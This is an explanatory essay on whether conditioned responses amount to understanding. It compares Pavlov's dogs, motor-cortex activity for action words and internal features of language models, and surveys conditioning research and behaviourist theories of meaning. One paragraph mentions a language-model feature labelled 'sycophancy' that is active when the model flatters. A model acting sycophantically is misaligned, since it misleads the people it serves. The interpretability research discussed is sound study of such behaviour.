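# Responding to a symbol and understanding its meaning: conditioned dogs, brain regions and artificial neural networks

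## Responding to a word and understanding it

People who understand a word respond to it in regular ways. Someone who hears "dog" thinks of dogs, and may look round for one. But regular responses to words and other cues also occur where it is much less clear that anyone understands them. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers have argued about what separates responding from understanding, and three cases cover most of the disagreement.

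A dog hears a sound and salivates. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), described a demonstration with a beating metronome, which the dog had learned to connect with food. Saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops in the course of 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where its food usually arrived and licked its lips. Pavlov saw no difference between the effect of the metronome and the effect of showing the dog real food. (His figures do differ somewhat: at the sight of food, saliva came after 5 seconds, with six drops in 15 seconds. He put the metronome's slow start down to special conditions of the experiment.)

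When a person reads the word "kick", part of the brain that controls the leg becomes active. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex*, had people read action words, with no other task, while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. Words for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick", activated different places along the strip of brain that controls movement. These places were next to, or overlapped with, the ones that became active when people moved their tongue, fingers or feet. The review *Action/Verb processing*, however, mentions some scanning studies in which the areas for hand and leg movements overlapped.

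An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Such a network might contain a unit that becomes active whenever "dog" appears in its input. This example is simplified, but researchers do report similar findings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses perhaps the best-known case, a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues announced that they had identified the internal representations of millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Sonnet is a large language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this tool rebuilds the activity at one point in a network as a weighted sum of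 a few components, chosen each time from a very large set.

In all of these cases, a response reliably follows the cue. Is that response the same as understanding the cue, part of understanding it, or something that merely accompanies it?

Activity in the leg area may be what understanding "kick" consists in, so that the word would mean nothing to a reader without it. It might instead supply one part of the meaning, such as the feel of the movement, while other parts of the brain supply the rest. Or the reader may already have understood the word, and the leg area becomes active afterwards as a side effect. The scan could look the same in all three cases. In *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words*, Mollo, Pulvermüller and Hauk (2016), two of whom had worked on the original experiment twelve years earlier, noted that people had taken such activity as evidence for strong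 theories of "embodied" meaning, which place meaning in the systems for perceiving and acting. They wrote that how the activity affects a person's performance with language was still an open question. To settle it, an experimenter has to change the activity on purpose and see what else changes.

The same doubt applies to the network. Templeton and colleagues labelled one unit "sycophancy" because it is active when the model is being sycophantic. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* grants that the model may be using the concept of sycophancy at such moments, perhaps as part of an explicit goal. But a unit might also encode a state of the model, such as uncertainty, and a system can presumably be uncertain without thinking about uncertainty, just as people can blush without thinking about embarrassment.

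Pavlov thought that science could do without asking whether the dog understands the signal. He measured saliva rather than movement partly because people are less tempted to read human feelings into it, and he held that new reflexes form so predictably that nobody needs to consider the dog's subjective states.

Hauk and colleagues suggested that their result could be explained by Hebbian learning, the principle that brain cells which are often active together become more strongly connected. On that account, the word and the movement have gone together often enough for one to set off brain activity belonging to the other. This seems a good deal like the dog's association between the metronome and food, which gives some reason to doubt that the reader's brain activity is deeper than the dog's salivation just because it happens in a human cortex.

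### Activation, reference, syntax and semantics

*Activation* is the level of activity of a neuron, a brain region or a unit in an artificial network. In an artificial network, it is a number that the program computes for each input. In a brain, experimenters have to estimate it from electrical signals or blood flow.

A *concept region* is a part of a brain or network whose activation tracks one concept, such as DOG, across many inputs. (The capitals mark the concept, as opposed to the English word.) The "dog" unit has not yet been shown to meet this definition. A unit that is active only at the letters d-o-g is a word detector, whereas a concept region for DOG should also be active at "hound" and "puppy", at a photograph of a terrier if the system handles pictures, and ideally not at "hot dog". *Position* (2025) uses a similar standard for artificial networks, calling a feature interpretable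 when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Both definitions describe a pattern that an outside observer can find, and neither requires the system to understand the concept or use the pattern in a particular way.

*Reference* is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. "Dog" refers to dogs, including those no speaker has ever met, even when no dog is nearby. Tracking requires much less. Tree rings reliably track wet and dry years, but hardly anyone would say that they refer to rainfall. Showing that a brain region's activation tracks dogs is therefore not enough to show that it refers to them.

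*Syntax* covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and *semantics* covers what the symbols mean. A person can reason correctly with words without knowing what they mean. Someone told that all blickets are daxes and that the thing in a box is a blicket can correctly conclude that it is a dax, with no idea what is in the box. A computer program is usually described as working on the shapes of its symbols, and much of the dispute about machines is over whether enough of the right processing could produce meaning, or whether meaning has to come from somewhere else.

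### Langer's signals and symbols

The American philosopher Susanne Langer drew a distinction that fits the three cases well. Her *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942) became one of the best-selling philosophy books in English of the twentieth century, with over 600,000 copies sold, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susanne Langer* (2026). It separates two jobs that one and the same word can do. A *signal* announces that something is there, has been there or is on its way: smoke is a signal of fire, and a whistle of a train about to leave. A *symbol* brings a thing to mind without announcing it. (The book's own word for a signal is "sign". In the 1951 preface, which stands in her *Prefaces to the Three Editions of Philosophy in a New Key*, Langer adopted "signal" from the philosopher Charles Morris, so that "sign" could cover both.)

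In Langer's example, a dog whose master is called James hears the name and looks for him, but a person who knows James asks, "What about James?" The dog takes the name as a cue that James is near, as it would his smell or footstep, while the person thinks of James and expects to hear something more about him. Langer also points out that nobody bows on hearing "Napoleon", and that an acquaintance's name may start gossip about him. The gossip is a response suited to his absence, and it would stop at once if a raised eyebrow gave warning that he was at the door.

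Langer also stated the difference more formally, by counting the terms in each relation. Signalling involves a subject, a signal and an object. It requires only that the signal and the object regularly occur together, that the subject cares about the object, and that the signal is easier to perceive. She suggested that the mechanism might be an elaborated conditioned reflex. Naming involves a subject, a symbol, an object and a conception, which is the subject's idea of the object. The name "James" calls up a conception, and it names the actual James because he fits that conception. In *The Lord of Creation* (1944), a magazine article, she added that a symbol may refer to something that is not the case, whereas a signal is tied to what is happening, has happened or will happen, and is misleading if the expected thing fails to occur.

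Langer's main evidence is a passage from the autobiography of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. Keller had learned to make finger-spelled words as a kind of game. Then one day her teacher held one of her hands under running water and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller realised that the finger movements were the name for water. She could already use signals before this, and knew she was going outdoors when she was handed her hat. In Langer's view, she now gained a way to mention water, conceive of it and remember it when she neither wanted nor expected it. But Keller wrote the passage as an adult with full command of language, so it can't show very reliably what her mind was like before.

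Langer cares about whether the dog has a conception of James, and she uses the question "What about James?" only as evidence of one. She says the question is "forever beyond the dog", but dogs can't talk, so a dog's failure to ask it is poor evidence that the dog has no conception of him. She offers no experiment on the point. Asking the question is also poor evidence of a conception when the comparison includes language models, because a model will readily produce those words whether or not anything like a conception lies behind them.

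It is unclear whether the word "dog" is a signal to a language model or a symbol that conveys a conception. Developers train the model to predict text, and "dog" is a good cue that "leash" or "bark" is coming. Described that way, it is a signal for more words. But one could also argue that predicting text very well, across stories, arguments and descriptions of things that never happened, requires something that functions as a conception.

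### What understanding might add

A conception is one proposal about what turns a response into understanding. The main candidates are these:

- An internal representation of the thing. Something in the dog would have to stand for the food, over and above a pathway from the ear to the salivary glands. Most cognitive psychologists would insist on this, and Langer's conceptions are one version of it.
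- Flexible use in inference. A person who understands "dog" can work out that a dog was once a puppy, and that a notice saying "no animals" applies to it. The philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom would insist on this. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things has, for Brandom, a reliable response and no concept of red.
- The possibility of error. If a state means DOG, then it should be wrong when a fox at dusk sets it off. If it means whatever sets it off, it can never be wrong, and it is hard to see how it means DOG in particular. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, who tried to explain meaning as part of the natural world, would insist on this one.
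- A connection to the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would insist that symbols explained only by further symbols never acquire a meaning of their own.
- Conscious experience. The philosopher John Searle would insist that meaning depends in the end on a mind capable of consciousness.

Behaviourists such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner would reject the whole list, because they think the right responses in the right circumstances are all there is to explain.

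The candidates also overlap. Error seems to need a state that represents something, since otherwise there is nothing to be wrong about. But Langer found error at the level of signals, where it takes the form of disappointment. For example, someone may take wet streets as a sign of rain and then learn that a sprinkler wagon wet them. If she is right, the capacity for mistakes is older and simpler than the use of symbols, so it can't be what separates Keller's understanding of "water" at the spout from her response to her hat.

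The ingredients of understanding can also occur separately, which is the main reason for comparing a dog, a brain and a network. The dog has eaten the food that the metronome announces, and few people now doubt that dogs feel hunger, but nobody has observed a dog using the sound to reason about metronomes. A language model trained only on text can produce pages of sound inference about dogs without ever having encountered one. The person reading "kick" has all the ingredients: she can reason about kicking, be wrong about it, do it and feel herself doing it. She is therefore the one clear case of understanding, but activity in the leg area of her brain is hard to interpret because a scan can't show which of the ingredients, if any, it belongs to.

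## What a conditioned dog learns

Pavlov's research on conditioning grew out of his work on digestion. According to Domjan's *What's Wrong With This Picture?*, two of Pavlov's assistants, Sigizmund Vul'fson and Anton Snarskii, carried out the first experiments. Dry food, sand and sour water all make a dog salivate without training when placed in its mouth. The assistants repeatedly gave dogs one of these substances, and after a number of trials the dogs also salivated when they saw it, before it was in their mouths.

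An *unconditioned stimulus*, such as food in the mouth, produces a response without training. A *conditioned stimulus* is a cue, such as a tone, that comes to produce a response because it has been paired with something that matters to the animal. The learned reaction to the cue is the *conditioned response*.

For the later experiments in *Conditioned Reflexes*, a small operation moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the dog's cheek so that the experimenter could collect the saliva and count the drops. The dog stood in a harness, and the experimenter worked from outside the room where possible, since a dog may respond to a person's footsteps instead of the intended cue. The experimenter started a metronome, delivered food some seconds later, and repeated this until the dog salivated at the sound of the metronome alone.

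Pavlov's discovery did not depend on a bell, although the popular story has one. Domjan says that Pavlov did not ring a bell, which may be too strong given how many cues the laboratory tried over the decades. Domjan also objects that the textbook diagram presents the cue as "neutral" and unrelated to the food. In the first experiments, the cue was the sight of the food itself. Outside the laboratory, too, cues usually have some existing connection with what they signal, as a dog's bark has with its bite. A metronome has no such connection with food, and in this respect it is more like a word than the sight of food is.

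Pavlov also noticed that dry food produces a lot of saliva and watery food much less, even when the dog only sees the food from a distance. The response therefore suited the food that was coming. The dog might just have learned to produce a lot of saliva at the sight of dry food, because that sight had been present when a lot of saliva flowed. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the dog had the food in mind.

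### A link to the response or a link to the food

Psychologists have two main accounts of what the dog learns. On the direct-link account, the metronome is ticking while the dog salivates at its food, and a connection forms between the ticking and the salivating. Afterwards the ticking sets off the response, and nothing in the dog has to stand for food. On the representation account, the connection runs from the ticking to an internal representation of the food, and this representation then produces the saliva. (The usual names are "stimulus-response" and "stimulus-stimulus" theory.)

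Counting drops of saliva can't show which account is right. García-Hoz (2003), in *Signalization and Stimulus-Substitution in Pavlov's Theory of Conditioning*, points out that both accounts can explain why the response to the cue resembles the response to food. Many writers have nevertheless assumed that the resemblance implies the direct-link account, and have attributed both ideas to Pavlov.

Pavlov held a version of the representation account. He thought that the cue became connected with the "cortical center" of the unconditioned stimulus, so that the cue could activate this center when the food was absent. He described conditioned stimuli as having "the character of signals", and García-Hoz finds the same idea throughout his lectures. In a 1903 lecture in Madrid, for example, Pavlov mentioned animals with poisonous saliva, which benefit from producing the poison when they first see or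 hear an enemy, before the enemy reaches them. But Pavlov's "center" was physiological, and whether activity there would be *about* food is a separate question.

Pavlov's view that the cue is a signal also differs from a more recent view that the animal learns that the cue *causes* the food. García-Hoz Rosales (2006), in *On the Nature of Relations Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning*, traces the causal view to several psychologists of the 1970s and rejects it. He argues that a metronome announces food without producing it, and that an animal can learn only a relation it experiences. I doubt the second claim, since people who watch a conjuror readily learn causal relations that don't exist. His stronger argument is that the regularities that would let an animal identify a cause would equally let it identify a signal. The conditioning experiments that the causal theorists cite therefore give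 little reason to prefer the causal view.

In *Why I Am Not a Cognitive Psychologist* (1977), Skinner argued that Pavlov, not the dog, associated the bell with the food, because to associate things is to join them. On his account, the dog merely begins to salivate when it hears the bell, and he saw no evidence that it has an internal copy of Pavlov's arrangement. If the dog's history and present condition are enough to predict its behaviour, an inner representation inferred from that same behaviour adds nothing to the prediction. A defender of representations therefore needs a case in which a dog or another animal does something we would not expect from its history with the cue.

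### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists made faster progress on how strong the link becomes than on what it connects. In the older view, its strength depended on how often the cue and the outcome occurred together. The American psychologist Robert Rescorla argued against this view for twenty years. In *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), he collected textbook descriptions of conditioning and wrote that "almost everything" in them was wrong.

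Part of his main evidence was an experiment with rats that he had published in 1968. The rats heard a tone for two minutes at a time and received brief, mild shocks through the floor. For some rats, a shock was equally likely whether the tone was on or off. Others were shocked just as often during the tone, but never when it was off. Only the second group learned to fear the tone. For the first group, it carried no information about shock. When shocks come only in the absence of the tone, animals learn to treat the tone as a signal that no shock is coming.

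Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that handles such results:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the strength of the link between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on a single trial.
- α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β on how quickly the animal learns about this particular outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1.
- λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. On a trial without the outcome, λ is 0.
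- ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present on the trial.

The part in brackets is the gap between what happens and what the cues together lead the animal to expect. In Rescorla's shorthand, animals learn only when they are surprised. Suppose that a dog starts with no link between the metronome and food, that αβ is 0.3 and that λ is 1. The first three trials go like this:

| Trial | Gap before learning (λ − ΣV) | Change (ΔV) | Strength afterwards (V) |
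|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147 | 0.657 |

Each trial adds less than the one before, because the food surprises the dog less. If the metronome then ticks without food, λ drops to 0. The strength changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.657), or about −0.20, and falls to about 0.46.

The sum over all the cues explains the *blocking* effect, which Leon Kamin reported in 1968. In a blocking experiment, two groups of animals receive a light and a tone together, followed by an outcome. One group has already learned that the light alone signals this outcome. That group later responds poorly to the tone alone, while the other group responds well, although both received the same number of tone-outcome pairings.

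Under the rule, if the light has already reached a strength of 1, the gap on the first joint trial is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the tone gains nothing. For animals that start from zero, the gap is 1 and the tone gains 0.30. Shorter training with the light should give weaker blocking. After the three trials in the table, for example, the gap is 0.343, and the tone still gains about 0.10 on the first joint trial. The rats that received shocks in silence fit the same pattern if the cage counts as a cue, because the cage comes to predict shock and the tone then gains little strength.

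The Rescorla-Wagner rule is not the only possible explanation of blocking. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two families of explanation, one in which the outcome loses its power to produce learning and another in which the cue does. Kamin's explanation and the Rescorla-Wagner rule belong to the first family, but a theory in which animals stop attending to redundant cues can also predict blocking.

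Rescorla compared an animal in one of these experiments to a scientist looking for a cause, and wrote of its "sophisticated representation of its world". This fairly describes how selective the learning is. But the Rescorla-Wagner rule produces blocking with a subtraction and one number for each cue, so sensitivity to information does not by itself show that the animal represents anything as food. Rescorla also noted that the rule is virtually identical to the *delta rule*, which researchers often used at the time to adjust the connections in artificial networks. A small network could therefore show blocking too, and few people would take this as a sign that it represents anything as food.

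The rule gives the strength of a link but not what the metronome is linked to. A value of 0.657 could describe a link between the metronome and salivation, or between the metronome and a detailed representation of meat powder. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change something other than the strength of the link.

### Spoiling the food after training

*Outcome devaluation* makes the food or other outcome unattractive after training, to test whether the response to the cue changes at once. Peter Holland and Rescorla published the classic experiments in 1975. In the basic design, rats first learn that a tone comes before food pellets. The experimenter then gives them the pellets in their home cages, without the tone, and makes them ill. When the tone later sounds without food, these rats respond to it much less than rats that had the same food and illness at separate times.

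The direct-link account is hard to reconcile with this result. The link between the tone and the response formed while the pellets were still good, and nothing has happened to the tone since. If the tone instead leads to a representation of the pellets, and the illness has changed what the pellets are worth to the rat, the response should be weaker. Skinner could reply that the illness is now part of the rat's history. But that history involves the pellets, and he would still have to explain how it affects the response to a tone that the rat never heard while it was ill.

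Devaluing the food through illness makes a better test than letting the rats eat until they are full. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) points out that a test straight after a filling meal requires little or no inference about what the food is now worth. In the illness procedure used there, the test comes days later and in a different place, so the rat has to apply the food's changed value to the cue.

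Holland and Rescorla also found responses that survived. In *second-order conditioning*, an animal first learns that a light signals food, and then that a tone signals the light. No food follows the tone, but the animal comes to respond to it anyway. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, gives the numbers for one of their experiments from the same year: 84 presentations of a light with two food pellets, followed by a phase with 16 presentations each of a click and the light. (The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain the result, because strength has no way to pass from one cue to an earlier one.)

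According to *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), when an experimenter then spoils the food, the animals stop responding to the light, which had signalled the food directly, but continue to respond to the tone. Their response to the tone therefore doesn't seem to depend on the food's current value. In *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) review evidence from experiments in which the light repeatedly appears without food or shock until animals no longer respond to it. The animals usually go on responding to the tone, so the tone doesn't seem to work by reminding them of the light either.

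This looks like the direct link that Skinner's critics thought they had got rid of, and *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* treats a link from the tone to the response as one possible explanation. Gostolupce and colleagues favour the view that the tone becomes connected with the emotional or motivational state that food brings on, so that the rat becomes excited at the tone without representing the pellets that once made it excited. They favour this view because the tone is probably not linked to the particular movements that the light had produced. Rats tend to rear up at a light and jerk their heads at a sound, and Holland found that a sound which had signalled a light still produced the reaction typical of sounds.

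The details of the training also matter. If the tone and the light come at the same moment, or if both cues are of the same kind, such as two coloured lights for a pigeon, the animal responds less to the second-order cue once the other cue stops producing a response. Reversing the two stages has a similar effect. In *sensory preconditioning*, the animal learns that the tone goes with the light before either is linked to food, and spoiling the food later reduces its response to the tone. During the first stage there was no excitement about food for the tone to become attached to, so the animal can connect the tone to the food only through the light.

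One finding in the review makes it hard to sort even single cues into two types. Once rats stop responding to the light, they no longer rear at the second-order tone, but they still jerk their heads and go to the food cup. The same tone seems to produce different responses by different routes in the same rat.

### What the cue brings to mind

Devaluation shows that the response depends on the food's current value, but it is weaker evidence of how much detail about the food the animal represents. Rescorla describes an experiment with Ruth Colwill in which rats could pull a chain for a food pellet or press a lever for liquid sucrose. While the rats were doing so, the experimenters presented a cue that had earlier signalled either food or sucrose. A cue for the reward that came from the chain increased chain pulling relative to lever pressing, and a cue for the reward that came from the lever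 did the reverse. General excitement about food would not favour one action over the other, so the cues must have carried some information about which reward was coming.

In 1981 Holland went further and used the cue in place of the food. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* explains the reasoning. Rats avoid a food if they are injected with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, after eating it. Holland first paired a tone with a flavoured food, then paired the tone with lithium chloride, with no food present. When he later offered the rats the food in their home cages, without the tone, they ate less of it than control rats did, even though the food and the illness had never occurred together. The natural explanation is that the tone called up a representation of the food, and that this representation became associated with the illness.

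The rats may have formed no such connection while they were ill. Instead, the food may have reminded them of the tone at the final test, and the tone of the illness. Holland tested this by giving some rats the food *before* the tone during training, which should have made it easier for the food to remind them of the tone. These rats did not avoid the food. In later experiments he used two cues and two foods, and the rats avoided the food whose cue had been paired with the illness. It is hard to see how they could have done this without something inside them that stood for one food and not the other.

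This result also complicates Langer's distinction between signals and symbols. Holland's tone is a signal by her standards, but the best explanation of its effect involves something like the conception she reserved for symbols, namely a representation of food that can take part in new learning when no food is present. This is still much less than the conception of James in her example. The tone has to call up the representation, and the experiment gives no evidence that the rat could call it up at will or use it to wonder about the food.

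The representation may also lose sensory detail with practice. In another experiment, rats heard one sound with sucrose 16 times and a different sound with it 112 times, and the experimenters then made some of them averse to sucrose. The rats later drank plain water while the sounds played. During the sound with 16 pairings, the averse rats made the faces that rats make at a nasty taste, and the others made the faces they make at a pleasant one. This difference was much smaller for the sound with 112 pairings. But the aversion reduced visits to the food cup by a similar amount for both sounds, so the sound with 112 pairings still evoked something that reflected the value of sucrose, though apparently little of its taste.

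*Training-Dependent Change in Content of Association in Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* (2021) reports a change of this general kind in mice. The experimenters adapted Holland's procedure. They gave the mice four daily sessions with an odour and sugar, and later gave them lithium chloride 90 seconds before the odour. They measured the drop in the number of pellets a mouse ate in 20 minutes as a fraction of what it had eaten before, so a mouse that went from 40 pellets to 30 would score 0.25. The groups were small, with 6 to 12 mice in each.

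### A cue for salt

In Holland's experiments the rats had at least learned that illness was bad. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when an outcome's value changes in a way the animal has never experienced. They ran salt solution into the mouths of 12 rats through a small tube. The solution was 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and it reliably disgusted them. Just before each dose, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever on the opposite side signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

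After at least 50 such pairings, the rats received injections that made their bodies react as though they lacked sodium, a condition they had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out with no salt. On its first appearance the rats approached, sniffed and gnawed it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do at a pleasant taste. They had not yet tasted salt in their new condition, and when they did later that day, they liked it. Once their sodium had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the lever.

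A direct link can't easily account for this, because the rats had learned only to get away from the salt lever. The control levers also rule out a general increase in interest, since the rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the lever that signalled nothing. However, Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive.

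They describe the change with a formula. Without its term for later events, the formula gives a cue's value at a given moment as r + log κ, where r is the value the animal learned in the past and κ (kappa) reflects the present state of its brain and body. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the cue's value is r. If r is −2 and κ rises to 20, the natural logarithm of κ is about 3 and the value rises to about +1, with no new learning. But if κ rose equally for every cue, the other two levers should have become more attractive too. So κ has to rise specifically for salt, and the lever has to evoke something in the rat related to salt. Robinson and Berridge think this is a sensory memory of saltiness rather than a memory of how good or bad the salt was.

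Rats may be able to use such a memory only for some purposes. In earlier experiments, rats that lacked sodium for the first time did not perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it in that state. A rat can apparently be drawn to a cue for salt before it can use the same knowledge to decide what to do. The appetite for salt is also old and specialised, so the lever experiment is weak evidence that rats could respond in the same way to an arbitrary change in an outcome's value.

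### From rats to dogs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rats, with a little from pigeons and mice, and it would be rash to assume that all of it applies to Pavlov's dogs. But Pavlov himself found second-order conditioning in dogs, although he described it as very weak in most cases, and the basic effect also occurs in animals as different as goldfish and monkeys. I see no reason to think that dogs are less able than rats to represent the food that a cue predicts. Pavlov's dog turned towards the place where its food usually arrived, which suggests that the metronome did more than make it salivate.

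The experiments mostly measured approach, activity and visits to a food cup, so their results may not apply to salivation. In rats, different responses to one cue can depend on different things. A dog might look for the food because it has a mental representation of the food, but salivate because the sound excites it. Testing this would require conditioning a dog with one kind of food, making that food unattractive on another day, and then measuring how much the dog salivates when the metronome sounds. Feeding the dog until it was full would be less informative, because a full dog may salivate less at everything.

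Few of these distinctions are part of the popular understanding of conditioning. *O Lugar do Condicionamento Pavloviano na Análise do Comportamento* (Benvenuti, Bernardy et al., 2026) translates Rescorla's 1988 paper into Portuguese and describes the misunderstandings Rescorla corrected as still widespread.

The misunderstanding matters when someone dismisses a response as "merely Pavlovian", whether in a dog, a person reading "kick" or a language model. The phrase could mean that the cue triggers a reaction without any representation of what it signals, as seems to happen with some second-order responses in rats. It could also mean only that the response was learned by association, which is equally true of the rats that avoided a food because the tone associated with it had been paired with illness. The Hebbian explanation of the "kick" result is Pavlovian in this second sense. It doesn't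 establish whether the brain activity represents kicking, just as salivation doesn't establish whether Pavlov's dog was thinking of food.

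## The theory that meaning is a conditioned response

For behaviourists, understanding a word is just responding to it in a way one has learned. The theory explains how people could learn words. A child who hears "hot" around hot things, for example, is conditioned to respond to the word. But people rarely react to a word as they would to the thing it refers to, so the theory's defenders had to work out what the learned response could be.

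### Pavlov's second signal system

Pavlov himself thought of words as conditioned stimuli, though unusual ones. In Lecture XXIII of *Conditioned Reflexes*, he urged "great reserve" in applying results from animals to people, but he also held that speech provides stimuli as real as any others. A word has accompanied many more things than the laboratory metronome, which signals food and little else. An adult has heard "food" together with tastes, smells, hunger and kitchens, and the word can evoke reactions associated with any of them.

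Pavlov later named this idea the *second signal system*. The first signal system consists of the sights, sounds and smells that signal things to an animal. Words are signals of those signals, and they make up the second system, which Pavlov thought only people have. For example, dark clouds signal rain, and the words "dark clouds" signal the clouds. Pavlov wrote about this in 1932, according to a message that Cole (2016) passed on to a mailing list in *Help needed finding LSV references to First and Second Signal Systems*. Signals of signals resemble second-order conditioning, but that effect was weak in Pavlov's dogs, while people easily follow talk about what a forecast said about clouds. Longer chains of signals are therefore unlikely to be the whole difference between dogs and people.

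The general idea was older than the name. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1925) wrote that for reflexology, which studied behaviour as a set of reflexes, it was "almost a truism" that speech is a system of conditional reflexes. After an official campaign for Pavlov's doctrines in 1950, Soviet psychologists had little choice but to use such terms. According to the message that Cole passed on, the psychologist Alexander Luria was obliged to talk this way. His colleague Olga Vinogradova remembered that the vocabulary of his lectures changed but their content remained real science. Pavlovian wording in Soviet work on language is therefore weak evidence that the researchers believed the theory.

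### Salivating at words

In *A Quantitative Study of Meaning by a Conditioned Salivary Technique* (1939), the American psychologist Gregory Razran tested whether a conditioned response to a word depends on the word's sound or its meaning. He showed people the words "style", "urn", "freeze" and "surf" many times while they were eating, until they salivated at the words alone. He measured the saliva by weighing cotton that had soaked it up in their mouths. Then he tried words he had never paired with food, some that sound like the original words ("stile", "earn", "frieze" and "serf") and some that are close to them in meaning ("fashion", "vase", "chill" and "wave").

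The words that sounded like the original words produced on average 37 per cent of the response to the originals, and the synonyms produced 59 per cent. If "urn" had come to produce an extra 100 milligrams of saliva, "earn" would produce about 37 extra milligrams and "vase" about 59.

An animal that knew no English and had learned to salivate at the sound of "urn" should also salivate at "earn" but not at "vase". To respond to "vase", Razran's participants must already have connected it with "urn", and eating in the laboratory could not have taught them that connection. Their salivation depended on their understanding of the words, so it does not explain that understanding. The training also did not change what the words meant to them, since learning to salivate at "urn" does not make someone think that urns are food.

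The figure of 37 per cent is well above zero, so sound mattered too. People might also connect "urn" with "vase" because the words occur in the same conversations, rather than because their meanings are similar. Testing a pair such as "urn" and "ashes", which go together but differ in meaning, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

Other researchers tried the method with other responses. In *Semantic conditioning*, Riess (1940) recorded changes in the electrical resistance of the skin. He first showed each person 50 words, four of which he later used for the conditioning. *An objective investigation of the dynamics of semantic systems* (Luria and Vinogradova, 1959) lists similar tests that used blood vessels, the electrical activity of the brain and the clotting of blood. It also describes a case in which the usual pattern reversed. The Russian word "diktor" (announcer), which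 sounds like "doktor", began to produce the conditioned response, while "lekar" and "vrach", which both mean doctor, stopped producing it. A conditioned response can therefore follow either sense or sound, which makes it an unreliable measure of meaning even in people who plainly understand the words.

### Morris and the disposition to respond

The philosopher Charles Morris, from whom Langer took the word "signal", addressed the problem that people don't respond to words as they respond to the things the words refer to. In an example from his *Signs, Language, and Behavior* (1946), a driver on his way to a town hears that a landslide has blocked the road. He takes a side road, whereas he would have to stop if he came upon the landslide itself.

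Morris (1948), in *Signs About Signs About Signs*, restated the book's two accounts of what makes something a sign. In the simpler account, a sign controls a person's behaviour towards a goal much as observing something else would. For example, the words affect the driver's route to the town as seeing the landslide would.

Morris's more exact account relies on a *disposition*, a readiness to do something if certain conditions arise. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, and in the same way the driver can be ready to turn off long before he reaches a junction. On this account, something is a sign if, in the absence of the thing itself, it causes a disposition to respond under certain conditions with the kind of behaviour that the thing would set off. The hearer need not move at the time. Sequences of behaviour are of the same kind if they start from similar objects and reach similar goals.

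This is a considerable improvement on treating meaning as a simple conditioned response, but critics soon found problems with it. The philosopher Max Black pointed out that a morphine injection influences how a dog responds to later events, yet nobody would say that the injection means anything. Morris replied that he had used a drug as an example himself, to show that influencing later responses is not enough to make something a sign. But he accepted that his exact account seemed to make every sign stand for some goal, which is absurd for a word such as "black". He admitted that the term "sign" needed a better grounding than he knew how to give it.

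Phillips (1950), in *The Concept "Disposition to Respond" in a Behavioral Semiotic*, objected that the test tells us nothing about signs that produce no visible behaviour. Someone who reads about a landslide in the Middle Ages, for example, has no road to avoid. Morris could insist that the reader has acquired some disposition, but an investigator would have no behaviour from which to identify it. This is mainly an objection to using the test to discover meanings. Morris described his approach as a choice of scientific vocabulary and did not intend it as a defence of behaviourism against the mind.

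The driver may also think the speaker is lying, in which case he understands the words but stays on the road. If "certain conditions" include his believing what he hears, the account needs a description of his beliefs, which is hard to give without mentioning what they are about.

### Osgood's response inside the body

The American psychologist Charles Osgood moved the response inside the person, where it could occur without any visible behaviour. One of his examples was the word "spider". The process goes roughly like this:

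1. A spider runs over a child's arm. The child jerks the arm away, tenses, cries out and feels their heart race.
2. Someone says "spider" at about the same time, and this happens on several occasions.
3. Some of the child's reactions, such as brushing the spider off, need a spider. Others, such as the tension and the racing heart, can occur without one. The word comes to evoke a faint fraction of these detachable reactions, which Osgood called r_m. It may eventually be so faint that it is only activity in the nervous system.
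4. This reaction produces a stimulus of its own, s_m, much as tensing a muscle produces a sensation.
5. The child learns to act on s_m by saying "ugh", checking under the bed or fetching a jar. None of these actions has to resemble the original fright.

The word triggers r_m, which produces s_m, which leads to an action. For Osgood, the meaning is the two middle steps, r_m and s_m. People can also learn words for things they have never encountered, because a new word can acquire reactions from words they already know. A child who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description that uses those words.

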